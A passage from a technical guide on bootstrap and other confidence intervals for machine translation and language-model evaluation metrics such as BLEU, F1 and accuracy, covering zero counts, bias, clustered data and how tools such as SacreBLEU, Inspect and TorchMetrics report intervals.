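| | Moses script | SacreBLEU's smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Resample with no matching 4-gram | 0 | 5.2 |
| Bootstrap mean | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Bootstrap standard error | 1.86 | 1.16 |
| Percentile interval | 0 to 9.7 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
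| Normal-approximation interval | 4.5 to 11.8 | 5.9 to 10.4 |
| Half-width interval, around the observed score | 3.3 to 13.0 | 5.9 to 10.4 |

The zeros distort the percentile interval and the half-width most. The interval's lower limit falls to 0, and the half-width more than doubles. Moses centres its half-width interval on the midpoint, so on its scale from 0 to 1 it would print about 0.048 ± 0.048 for a system that scored 0.081.

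If four sentences instead of three had a matching 4-gram, only 1.2% of resamples would score zero. Smoothing would then not change the percentile limits, because the zeros would lie outside the middle 95% of resampled scores. The zeros would still widen the normal-approximation interval by making the bootstrap standard error 27% larger.

Few systems are this weak. The worst of the six systems that Koehn compared, which translated from Finnish, had a 4-gram precision of 7.8%, which would give about 27 matches in 20 sentences of this length. Zero counts are mainly a problem for poor translations, very short sentences or test sets of a handful of sentences. Smoothing mostly solves this problem, but the lower limit of 5.2 then depends on counting zero matches as half a match.

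### Why the bootstrap mean tends to be too low

Even without zeros, BLEU's formula tends to make the bootstrap mean lower than the observed score. The fourth root grows more slowly as precision rises, so gaining a match raises the score less than losing one lowers it. In the example, going from three matching 4-grams to four raises BLEU by 0.6, and going from three to two lowers it by 0.8.

If only one of the four precisions varies, and its standard error is a fraction v of its value, the bootstrap mean is lower than the observed score by a fraction of roughly

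(3/32) × v²

In the example, v is 0.53, and the formula gives a drop of 2.7%, which matches the smoothed bootstrap mean. This bias disappears if all four precisions rise and fall in proportion, and it shrinks quickly as the test set grows because v² is proportional to 1/n.

The brevity penalty adds a bias that shrinks more slowly. Suppose that 20 translations have the same total length as their references, 400 words, but the differences in length between individual translations and their references have a standard deviation of 3 words. About half of the resamples are then shorter than their references and are penalized, while the longer ones get no bonus. The average penalty is about 0.987, which would lower a BLEU score of 30 to 29.6. Both this bias and the standard error are proportional to 1/√n, so their ratio is the same with 2,000 sentences as with 20. The bias is much smaller when the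 translations are clearly longer than the references.

SacreBLEU's documentation shows two systems whose bootstrap mean on a full test set is lower than their actual score (26.6 against 26.7, and 15.4 against 15.5). This is weak evidence, because the program rounds to one decimal place and a gap of a few hundredths can appear as 0.1. The other three systems in the table show no gap. Neither do any of the chrF scores, which use no brevity penalty and are based on far more plentiful character matches.

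Papineni and colleagues offer better evidence for small sets. They scored five sets of translations, three by machines and two by humans, on about 500 sentences, then divided the sentences into 20 blocks of 25 and averaged the block scores. All five averages were below the full score. The worst machine scored 0.0527 on the full set and 0.051 on average over the blocks, and the better human scored 0.2571 and 0.256. The gaps are between 3% and 15% of the standard deviation of the block scores. (Block averages also weight sentences slightly differently, which may explain part of the gap.)

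This bias affects the percentile interval and a half-width interval around the bootstrap mean most, because both include it twice. With a bias of 0.15 standard errors, the largest in Papineni's data, a 95% percentile interval would lie entirely below the true score on 4.8% of test sets and entirely above it on 1.2%. For a normal-approximation interval around the observed score, these rates would be 3.5% and 1.7%. Bias is therefore a smaller problem on 25 sentences than overly narrow intervals or zero counts, and it makes systems look slightly worse than they are.

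### Averaging sentence scores instead

An evaluator could avoid pooled counts by scoring each sentence separately and taking the average, which allows an ordinary t interval. The result is a different metric, however. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, explain the difference with a simplified BLEU, the number of matches mᵢ divided by the number of n-grams wᵢ. The pooled score is

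Σmᵢ / Σwᵢ = Σ (wᵢ/w) × (mᵢ/wᵢ)

where w is the total number of n-grams. Pooling therefore weights each sentence by its length, while a plain average weights all sentences equally. The two can be far apart. *The TCG CREST -- RKMVERI Submission* (2025) reports a BLEU score of 0.2093 for the pooled output of a speech translation system and 0.1656 for the average over audio files. An interval for one of these numbers says nothing reliable about the other, yet authors seldom say which they used. Cavalin and colleagues checked 345 machine translation papers, 341 of which reported BLEU, and only 10 stated how they combined the sentences.

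Their main experiment used 492 sets of system outputs from the 2023 WMT evaluation. They compared pooled BLEU with the average of sentence scores and with the bootstrap mean of pooled BLEU, which they computed from 1,000 resamples of 1,000 sentences. On three language pairs with detailed human ratings, pooled BLEU had a correlation of 0.43 with those ratings, the sentence average 0.78 and the bootstrap mean 0.76. They conclude that a pooled score for a whole test set is no more robust than a score for a single sentence, and that researchers should stop using pooled scores.

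These results are hard to accept. The bootstrap mean of pooled BLEU should be almost the same as pooled BLEU, as it is in SacreBLEU's examples. In this study, pooled BLEU averaged 0.29 and its bootstrap mean 0.43, with a correlation of only 0.53. The bias described above is far too small to explain the gap and has the opposite sign. A scoring program that read only the first sentence of each set would explain the whole pattern, because pooled BLEU would then behave like a single sentence's score and its bootstrap mean like an average over sentences. Whatever the cause, Koehn's 300-sentence test sets contradict the claim that pooled scores gain nothing from more data. The algebra is sound, and a sentence average may still be a reasonable choice, but the experiment is not a good reason to abandon pooled scores.

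### F1

F1 also depends on pooled counts. A classifier's result on each text is a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a false negative (FN) or a true negative, and

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The bootstrap redraws the texts, recounts the outcomes and recomputes F1. As with BLEU, averaging F1 over single texts would be wrong. The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so a large test set can still contain little information about F1.

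Bowyer and colleagues derive an approximate standard error for F1 that requires no resampling:

SE = √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

They also propose a Bayesian interval that extends the Beta interval for accuracy to four outcomes, using a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The program adds 1 to each of the four counts, draws 2,000 sets of probabilities from the corresponding Dirichlet distribution, computes F1 for each set and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

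Suppose a classifier gets eight true positives, one false positive, one false negative and ten true negatives. F1 is 0.889. The intervals are:

| Interval | Limits |
|---|---|
| Normal-approximation, with the formula above | 0.736 to 1.042 |
| Percentile | 0.667 to 1 |
| Half-width, around the observed score | 0.722 to 1.056 |
| Dirichlet | 0.600 to 0.948 |

About 12% of resamples contain neither of the two errors and so have an F1 of 1, which puts the upper percentile limit at 1. If the classifier had made no errors, all three bootstrap intervals would have had zero width.

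In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, percentile intervals for F1 had systematically low coverage, while the Dirichlet interval's coverage stayed close to nominal. But the simulations drew their data from the same uniform prior that the Dirichlet interval assumes, which guaranteed correct coverage on average, as it did for the Beta interval. Although that prior treats every combination of the four probabilities as equally plausible, it is not neutral about F1, because it implies an even chance that F1 is below 0.45. The interval will therefore tend to be too low for a strong classifier on a small test set. This is a milder fault than a bootstrap interval of zero width, so the Dirichlet interval seems the better choice when errors are few.

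### What neighbouring sentences have in common

All the intervals so far assume that each unit is a separate random draw. Sentences from one document usually break this assumption, because they share a topic, a style and often an author. For example, a system that mistranslates fishing terms will make errors in many sentences of a debate about fisheries.

Koehn measured the effect on his 30,000 sentences from the European Parliament. When he cut them into 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, the same system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37 across the blocks. When he instead formed 100 sets of 300 by taking sentences at regular intervals across the corpus, the scores ranged only from 27 to 31.

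The range of 100 roughly normal scores is typically about five standard deviations, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3.2 BLEU for the blocks and 0.8 for the spread-out sets. The variance for the blocks is then about 16 times as large, so a block of 300 consecutive sentences was about as informative about the whole corpus as 19 sentences spread across it.

Such a large effect does not require neighbouring sentences to be very similar. If m units from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of their average is larger than that of m independent units by a factor of

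1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If every pair of n sentence scores has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the scores were independent. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by about 16. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, but the formula is a fair guide to how correlation affects its variance.

Bootstrapping the sentences within one block would not reveal this, because resampling them individually breaks up the order of the text and a single block contains no information about how much other debates differ. Koehn's first two bootstrap intervals for spread-out sets extended 2.1 and 2.75 points either side of the centre. Intervals of that size around the block scores would contain the score for the whole corpus only about 50% to 60% of the time, whereas his 97 successes in 100 came from the spread-out sets.

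### Resampling whole documents

The remedy is to resample whole documents. For BLEU, the program adds up the ten counts within each document, draws as many documents as the test set contains, with replacement, and computes the score from the drawn documents' total counts. Resamples will vary in length if the documents do, but this is harmless because the formula uses totals. To compare two systems, the program scores both on the same resampled documents.

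The sample size n is then the number of documents, because the documents are the independent draws. In the earlier example, four of the 20 translated sentences scored 50 and the rest scored 90. Suppose the sentences came from four documents of five sentences each, and all four bad translations were in the same document. The document averages are 90, 90, 90 and 58. Resampling documents instead of sentences raises the bootstrap standard error from 3.58 to 6.93.

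| Interval | Redrawing sentences | Redrawing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 74 to 88 | 66 to 90 |
| Normal-approximation | 75.0 to 89.0 | 68.4 to 95.6 |
| Half-width, around the observed score | 75 to 89 | 70 to 94 |

Changing how the interval is constructed does not correct for resampling the wrong unit. Switching between the three constructions moves the sentence-based limits by at most one point, while resampling documents instead of sentences moves them by up to 8 points. BCa and the bootstrap-t would not help either, because they correct for skewness, not dependence.

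Resampling documents brings back the problems of small n. With four documents, even the wider intervals in the table are too narrow. The ordinary t interval for the four document averages is 56.5 to 107.5, which suggests that four documents provide little information about documents in general. If each document had contained one bad translation, all four averages and every resampled score would have been 82. The bootstrap interval would then have had zero width, even though the true score would still have been uncertain.

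### Several questions about one passage

Reading comprehension tests have the same structure when they ask several questions about each passage. For an average score, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues write as

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

Here n is still the number of questions, yᵢ is the score on question i and ȳ is the average. The sum runs over all pairs of different questions about the same passage, counting each pair in both orders. When scores within a passage tend to be on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula gives 6.93 for the 20 sentences with all the bad translations in one document, the same as redrawing the documents.

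Bowyer and colleagues tested several intervals on simulated pass-or-fail data of this kind. They drew an overall accuracy θ for the model, then a separate accuracy for each passage from a Beta distribution centred on θ, with a parameter d controlling how much the passages differed. They compared the central limit theorem formula, the bootstrap and a Bayesian interval, each with and without accounting for the passages. Only the Bayesian interval that accounted for the passages had the right coverage at all sample sizes. The clustered standard error still gave poor coverage on small tests.

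The Bayesian program works like the program for comparing two models, except that it draws pairs of θ and d and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of correct answers for each passage. Unlike the bootstrap, it can account for passages unlike any in the test set.

The simulation was a severe test. In its model, two answers about the same passage have a correlation of 1/(d + 1), and d averaged 1, so the correlation was typically around 0.5, ten times the value implied by Koehn's blocks. The Bayesian method also had an advantage because it assumed the distribution of d that had generated the data. Its coverage stayed good when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of θ or fixed θ at 50%, 80% or 95%, but in the fixed-accuracy tests they still drew d from the assumed distribution. It is less certain how reliable the method is when passages differ more or less than expected.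 The method applies only to right-or-wrong answers, so for BLEU or F1, redrawing whole documents remains the practical option.

### Choosing the unit

The right unit to resample depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to. If the documents are a sample from a larger supply, the bootstrap should resample documents. If the test has fixed categories, such as news and software, and the evaluator cares only about those, the categories are not a random sample, so the bootstrap should resample documents within each one.

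The result can also depend on whether scores are averaged over units or over documents. To build reference translations for the 2026 WMT evaluation, *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) scored candidate translations in small units and averaged the scores within each document. Spoken documents had 7.8 units on average and software documents 17.4. An average over all units would therefore give a typical software document more than twice the weight of a spoken one, while an average over documents weights them equally. A bootstrap measures the uncertainty of the average it is given, so it cannot show whether the other average would give a different result.

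Evaluators can avoid much of the dependence between sentences when they build the test set. Koehn advises taking sentences from different parts of a larger collection. If sentences in the same document have a correlation of 0.05, 300 sentences from 10 documents give about as much information as 122 independent sentences, and 300 from 100 documents give about as much as 273. Tests that require whole documents can't spread their sentences this way, but they can include more documents. The 2026 WMT test set has 198 documents for each language pair with English as the source, enough to resample whole documents without the worst small-sample problems.

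## Which interval each evaluation tool reports

Most evaluators leave the resampling to a program and copy the numbers it prints. For the 20 translated sentences with an average mark of 82, one program would report a standard error of 3.67, another a half-width of 7, a third percentile limits of 74 and 88, and a fourth t limits of 74.3 and 89.7. All four results are correct, but a reader who sees only "82 ± 3.67" or "82 ± 7" has to find out which program produced the number and what it computes.

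### What "± 0.6" can mean

If a paper reports a BLEU score of 22.7 ± 0.6, the 0.6 could be the half-width of a 95% interval or a standard error.

| If 0.6 is | Standard error | Coverage of 22.1 to 23.3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 95% half-width | 0.31 | about 95% | 22.1 to 23.3 |
| a standard error | 0.60 | about 68% | 21.5 to 23.9 |

About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre. An interval of one standard error either side of the average covers the true score less often than that on small test sets. If the marks are normally distributed, it covers the true score on 66% of test sets with 10 units and 63% of those with five.

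The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two systems differ by 1.2 BLEU, their scores vary independently, and each score is reported with "± 0.6". The difference is significant if 0.6 is a half-width, because the half-width for the difference is then 0.85, but not if 0.6 is a standard error, which makes that half-width 1.66.

Some authors instead put the standard deviation of the unit scores after the ± sign. For the 20 sentences, that would be 82 ± 16.4. The 16.4 describes how much the translations differ in score, and it doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

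For pass-or-fail scores, a reader can often tell from the size of a ± figure whether it is a standard error, because the standard error of an accuracy is never more than about 50/√n percentage points. Cohen and colleagues report 33.89 ± 2.50 on 1,319 mathematics problems. The standard error could be at most 1.38, so 2.50 must be something else. It is close to 2.55, which is 1.96 times the formula's standard error and the half-width of a 95% normal-approximation interval.

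The same check doesn't work for scores without a known range. In the table of answer lengths, one model averages 941.02 ± 6.98 tokens over 5,000 answers. If 6.98 is the half-width of a 95% interval, individual lengths have a standard deviation of about 250 tokens. If it is a standard error, their standard deviation is about 490 tokens. Both are plausible, so the reader has to rely on the caption, which labels 6.98 as coming from a 95% percentile bootstrap interval.

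### Machine translation tools

Moses and SacreBLEU both print a half-width after the ± sign. Moses centers the interval on the midpoint of the percentile limits, while SacreBLEU centers it on the bootstrap mean. Moses labels its output "95% confidence interval" and SacreBLEU heads its results table "μ ± 95% CI", but neither label specifies how the interval is computed.

SacreBLEU prints a signature containing much of what another researcher needs to repeat the calculation. This short string lists the number of resamples, the random seed, the tokenizer, the smoothing method and the program version. The documentation strongly recommends publishing it. The signature doesn't include the number of sentences or the kind of interval, so an author has to add those. Moses sets no seed, so two runs on the same files will usually print slightly different intervals.

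Both programs resample individual sentences, so a user whose test set consists of a few long documents has to resample the documents outside these programs. To help with this, SacreBLEU can print the document identifier of every sentence for some of the WMT test sets.

Evaluatio, a Python package that adds statistical comparisons to SacreBLEU, is more explicit, documenting that its function `bleu_ci` computes a percentile interval. The user must choose the number of resamples and the confidence level, because neither has a default. By default, the function turns on "effective order", which drops the longer n-grams when their counts are zero, while SacreBLEU leaves it off for BLEU. An author who reports SacreBLEU's score with Evaluatio's interval should turn it off in `bleu_ci`, so that both refer to the same metric.

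Evaluatio's documentation also lists chrF among the metrics that users can test with sentence scores. SacreBLEU pools chrF's character counts over the whole test set, just as it pools counts for BLEU, so a test on the average of sentence scores would apply to a different version of chrF from the one SacreBLEU reports.

MultEval also measures the uncertainty that comes from tuning a translation system. The optimizer can end with different weights each time, so the score may change even on a fixed test set. MultEval implements the method in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation* (Clark, Dyer and colleagues, 2011). As reproduced in lecture slides from UMass (2018), the method is to tune the system several times, translate the test set with each version and bootstrap each output separately. The resulting statistic, s_sel, is intended to reflect both the choice of sentences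 and the instability of the optimizer. A large value suggests that the researcher needs more runs, and perhaps a larger test set. An interval from Moses or SacreBLEU applies to one output of one system, so it doesn't include the variation between tuning runs.

COMET is a metric that scores translations with a neural network. Its `comet-compare` command uses a paired t-test and Koehn's bootstrap to test whether the difference between systems is significant, which makes it the right tool for ranking two systems. A researcher who wants an interval for one system can compute an ordinary t interval from the sentence scores, because COMET's score for a test set is their average.

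### Language-model evaluation frameworks

The lm-evaluation-harness reports a standard error, and the user computes the interval from it. For metrics other than averages, it estimates the standard error by bootstrap, with 100,000 resamples by default according to its *Entry Points*. With that many resamples, simulation noise in the standard error is only about 0.2%. Setting the number of resamples to zero turns off every standard error, including those that need no resampling. In its usual parallel mode, the program draws resamples in blocks of 1,000 and ignores any remainder, so a request for 1,500 produces 1,000.

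Perplexity needs more care than the other metrics because the program bootstraps the perplexity itself, not its logarithm. The user can still get a log-scale interval from the printed numbers, since the standard error divided by the perplexity approximates the standard error of the logarithm. In the earlier example, the perplexity was 20.1 with a bootstrap standard error of 4.1, a ratio of 0.204. Dividing and multiplying 20.1 by e^(1.96 × 0.204) gives an interval of 13.5 to 30.0, close to the 13.6 to 29.7 from working on the log scale throughout.

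Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers more choice. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes four functions:

- `stderr()` gives the formula's standard error.
- `bootstrap_stderr()` gives the bootstrap standard error from 1,000 resamples.
- `ci()` gives the limits of a t interval or, if the user asks for it, a percentile interval from 1,000 resamples.
- `ci_wilson()` gives the limits of a Wilson interval.

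Most built-in scorers report accuracy and `stderr()` by default, so a perfect score would come with a standard error of zero. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson function for right-or-wrong scores, but users have to select it. It also suggests using `ci()` to see whether two models' intervals overlap, which is a poor test of a difference when both models answered the same questions.

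The Wilson function also accepts scores between 0 and 1, such as a question's average over three runs. The binomial formulas don't strictly fit such scores, and the interval tends to be too wide because right-or-wrong scores have the largest variance of any scores between 0 and 1 with the same mean. For example, if every question is equally hard and the runs are independent, averaging three runs cuts the variance to a third, and the Wilson interval is about 1.7 times as wide as it needs to be.

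For questions that share a passage, Inspect can use a clustered standard error or resample whole clusters. The clustered Wilson interval replaces the number of questions, n, with an effective sample size estimated from how much the clusters differ. When a model answers every question correctly, the clusters don't differ, and the function uses the full number of questions. Twenty correct answers about four passages then count as 20 independent successes, so the interval is likely to be too narrow.

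Repeated runs can inflate n in a similar way. By default, Inspect averages the runs of each question before computing a standard error. If the user turns this step off, `stderr()` treats every run as a separate observation. With five runs per question and a model that gives the same answer to a question on every run, the standard error is less than half its correct size.

Results from different versions of Inspect may not be comparable. Older documentation from UK Government BEIS lists a bootstrap standard deviation among the default metrics for model-graded answers, while the current version lists `stderr()`. On 10 questions, the bootstrap figure would be about 5% smaller.

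Two papers that both report "F1" with a standard error could be reporting different quantities. Inspect computes F1 for each answer by comparing its words with the target, then averages the scores, so the formula for the standard error of a mean applies. The lm-evaluation-harness computes a single F1 from all the predicted labels, so it has to bootstrap the standard error.

NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator prints a score with lower and upper limits. The documentation describes them as "95% CI via bootstrap resampling (10,000 iterations)", which gives the number of resamples but not how the limits are calculated from them.

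### General-purpose libraries

TorchMetrics, a metrics library for the PyTorch machine learning framework, has a wrapper that can bootstrap any of its metrics. According to Lightning AI's *Bootstrapper*, the wrapper returns the mean and standard deviation of the resample scores, and optionally percentiles. It does not return the observed score, which the user must compute separately.

The default is 10 resamples. A standard deviation computed from 10 values is typically off by nearly a quarter, and the average of those values is about a third of a standard error away from the observed score. If the bootstrap distribution is normal and has the correct spread, this simulation noise alone reduces the coverage of the interval "mean ± 1.96 standard deviations" from 95% to about 91%. Percentile limits would be worse, enclosing on average only about four fifths of the full bootstrap distribution,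 because 10 values are too few to estimate a 2.5th percentile.

An example in the documentation uses 20 random answers to five-option questions and 20 resamples, and outputs a mean of 0.2089 and a standard deviation of 0.0772. Accuracy on 20 answers can only be a multiple of 0.05, so the observed value was probably 0.20, for which the standard error should be about 0.09. The standard deviation in the output is about 15% too small, a typical error for 20 resamples.

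By default, TorchMetrics resamples by drawing a separate count for each unit from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 and including the unit that many times. A resample from 20 sentences therefore contains 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Lightning AI notes that this approximates the ordinary bootstrap when there are many units. For an average over a few units, the varying size spreads the resample scores out a little more, which almost exactly cancels the narrowness bias. With enough resamples, the standard error for the 20 sentences would be 3.68, compared with 3.58 from the ordinary bootstrap and 3.67 from the formula.

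The alternative setting, "multinomial", redraws units within each batch, so the batch size determines how much too narrow the interval is. Batches of four make the standard error about 13% too small. With batches of one, every resample is identical and the standard error is zero.

SciPy's `bootstrap` function returns both limits of the interval, the bootstrap standard error and all B resample scores. It uses BCa unless the user selects the percentile or basic interval, so "we computed 95% intervals with SciPy" usually means BCa.

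### The tools side by side

| Tool | Metrics | Construction | Centre printed | Default resamples | Seed | Does the label name the construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses | BLEU, NIST | Half-width | Midpoint; observed score on a separate line | 1,000 | Not set | No |
| SacreBLEU | BLEU, chrF, TER | Half-width | Bootstrap mean, next to the observed score | 1,000 | 12345 | No |
| Evaluatio, `bleu_ci` | BLEU | Percentile | None documented | User must choose | No setting listed | Yes |
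| lm-evaluation-harness, averages | Accuracy, exact match and others | Standard error from the formula | Observed score | None needed | None needed | Yes, as a standard error |
| lm-evaluation-harness, other metrics | BLEU, chrF, F1, perplexity and others | Bootstrap standard error | Observed score | 100,000 | Settings for the whole run | Yes, as a standard error |
| Inspect, `stderr()` | Averages | Standard error from the formula | Observed score, as a separate metric | None needed | None needed | Yes |
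| Inspect, `bootstrap_stderr()` | Averages | Bootstrap standard error | Observed score, as a separate metric | 1,000 | No setting listed | Yes |
| Inspect, `ci()` | Averages | Student's t; percentile optional | None, only limits | 1,000, for the percentile option | No setting listed | Only in the settings |
| Inspect, `ci_wilson()` | Right-or-wrong scores | Wilson | None, only limits | None needed | None needed | Yes |
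| TorchMetrics | Any in the library | Bootstrap standard deviation; percentiles optional | Bootstrap mean | 10 | No setting listed | Only as "std" |
| SciPy, `bootstrap` | Any function of the data | BCa; percentile and basic optional | None, only limits | 9,999 | Optional | Only in the settings |

TER, in the SacreBLEU row, counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference.

When a program doesn't name its construction, the user can often identify it with a small test. Give the program 19 ones and one zero, and compare the 95% limits with these:

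| Construction | Limits for 19 right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| Student's t | 84.5% to 105.5% |
| Percentile | 85% to 100% |
| Normal-approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% |
| Half-width, around the observed score | 87.5% to 102.5% |
| Basic | 90% to 105% |

Some programs cap the upper limit at 100%, but the lower limit still differs. The percentile and normal-approximation limits are the hardest to tell apart. Every resample score is a multiple of 5%, so a percentile limit should normally be a multiple of 5% too, while the normal-approximation limit will change slightly with the seed.

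### Rebuilding one interval from another

A reader may want a different construction from the one in a paper. Whether that is possible depends on what the program printed.

| Printed output | Normal-approximation | Percentile | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score and bootstrap standard error | Exact | No | Approximate |
| Observed score and percentile limits | Approximate | Exact | Exact |
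| Observed score, midpoint and half-width (Moses) | Approximate | Exact | Exact |
| Observed score, bootstrap mean and half-width (SacreBLEU) | Approximate | No | Exact |
| Bootstrap mean and standard deviation (TorchMetrics) | Around the bootstrap mean only | No | Approximate, around the bootstrap mean |
| Observed score and all B resample scores | Exact | Exact | Exact |

The approximate entries rely on a 95% percentile interval being about 3.92 standard errors long. For the 20 sentences with four bad translations, dividing the interval's length of 14 by 3.92 gives 3.57, almost the same as the actual bootstrap standard error of 3.58. For the 20 sentences with two complete failures, the estimate is 5.10 and the actual standard error is 5.37. With 19 right answers out of 20, the estimate is 3.8 percentage points instead of 4.9, because the percentile interval stops at 100%. The conversion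 is therefore least reliable near the end of the scale.

The basic interval needs only the observed score and the percentile limits, while even all B resample scores are not enough for BCa.

A reader can work out the number of right answers from a plain accuracy and n, and then compute any interval in this section for that model. A comparison of two models also depends on which questions each one got right.

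Publishing unit scores removes this problem. The lm-evaluation-harness keeps the model's output for every item by default, and Inspect can recompute metrics from its logs. Readers who have these files can choose their own interval, resample whole documents or compare two systems on the same items.

### What a paper should state

Six details are enough for a reader to interpret an interval and, with the data, to reproduce it:

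- The unit that the program redrew, such as the sentence, the document or the question. If the model answered each question several times, the paper should also explain how the runs were combined.
- n, the number of those units that received a score. Inspect's documentation warns that skipping items with missing values can change a standard error by itself, so the size of the original data set may be the wrong number.
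- The construction and its confidence level, or a clear statement that the number after ± is a standard error.
- The centre, if the interval is symmetric. It could be the observed score, the bootstrap mean or the midpoint.
- The number of resamples.
- The random seed, together with the program and its version, since defaults change.

All of this fits in a table caption. For the 20 sentences from four documents, with all the bad translations in one document, the caption could read: "Average mark 82 (20 sentences). 95% percentile interval 66 to 90, from 10,000 resamples of whole documents (n = 4), seed 12345." It doesn't need to give a centre for the interval, because a percentile interval has none. It also shows that the interval depends on only four documents, which "82 ± 12" does not show.
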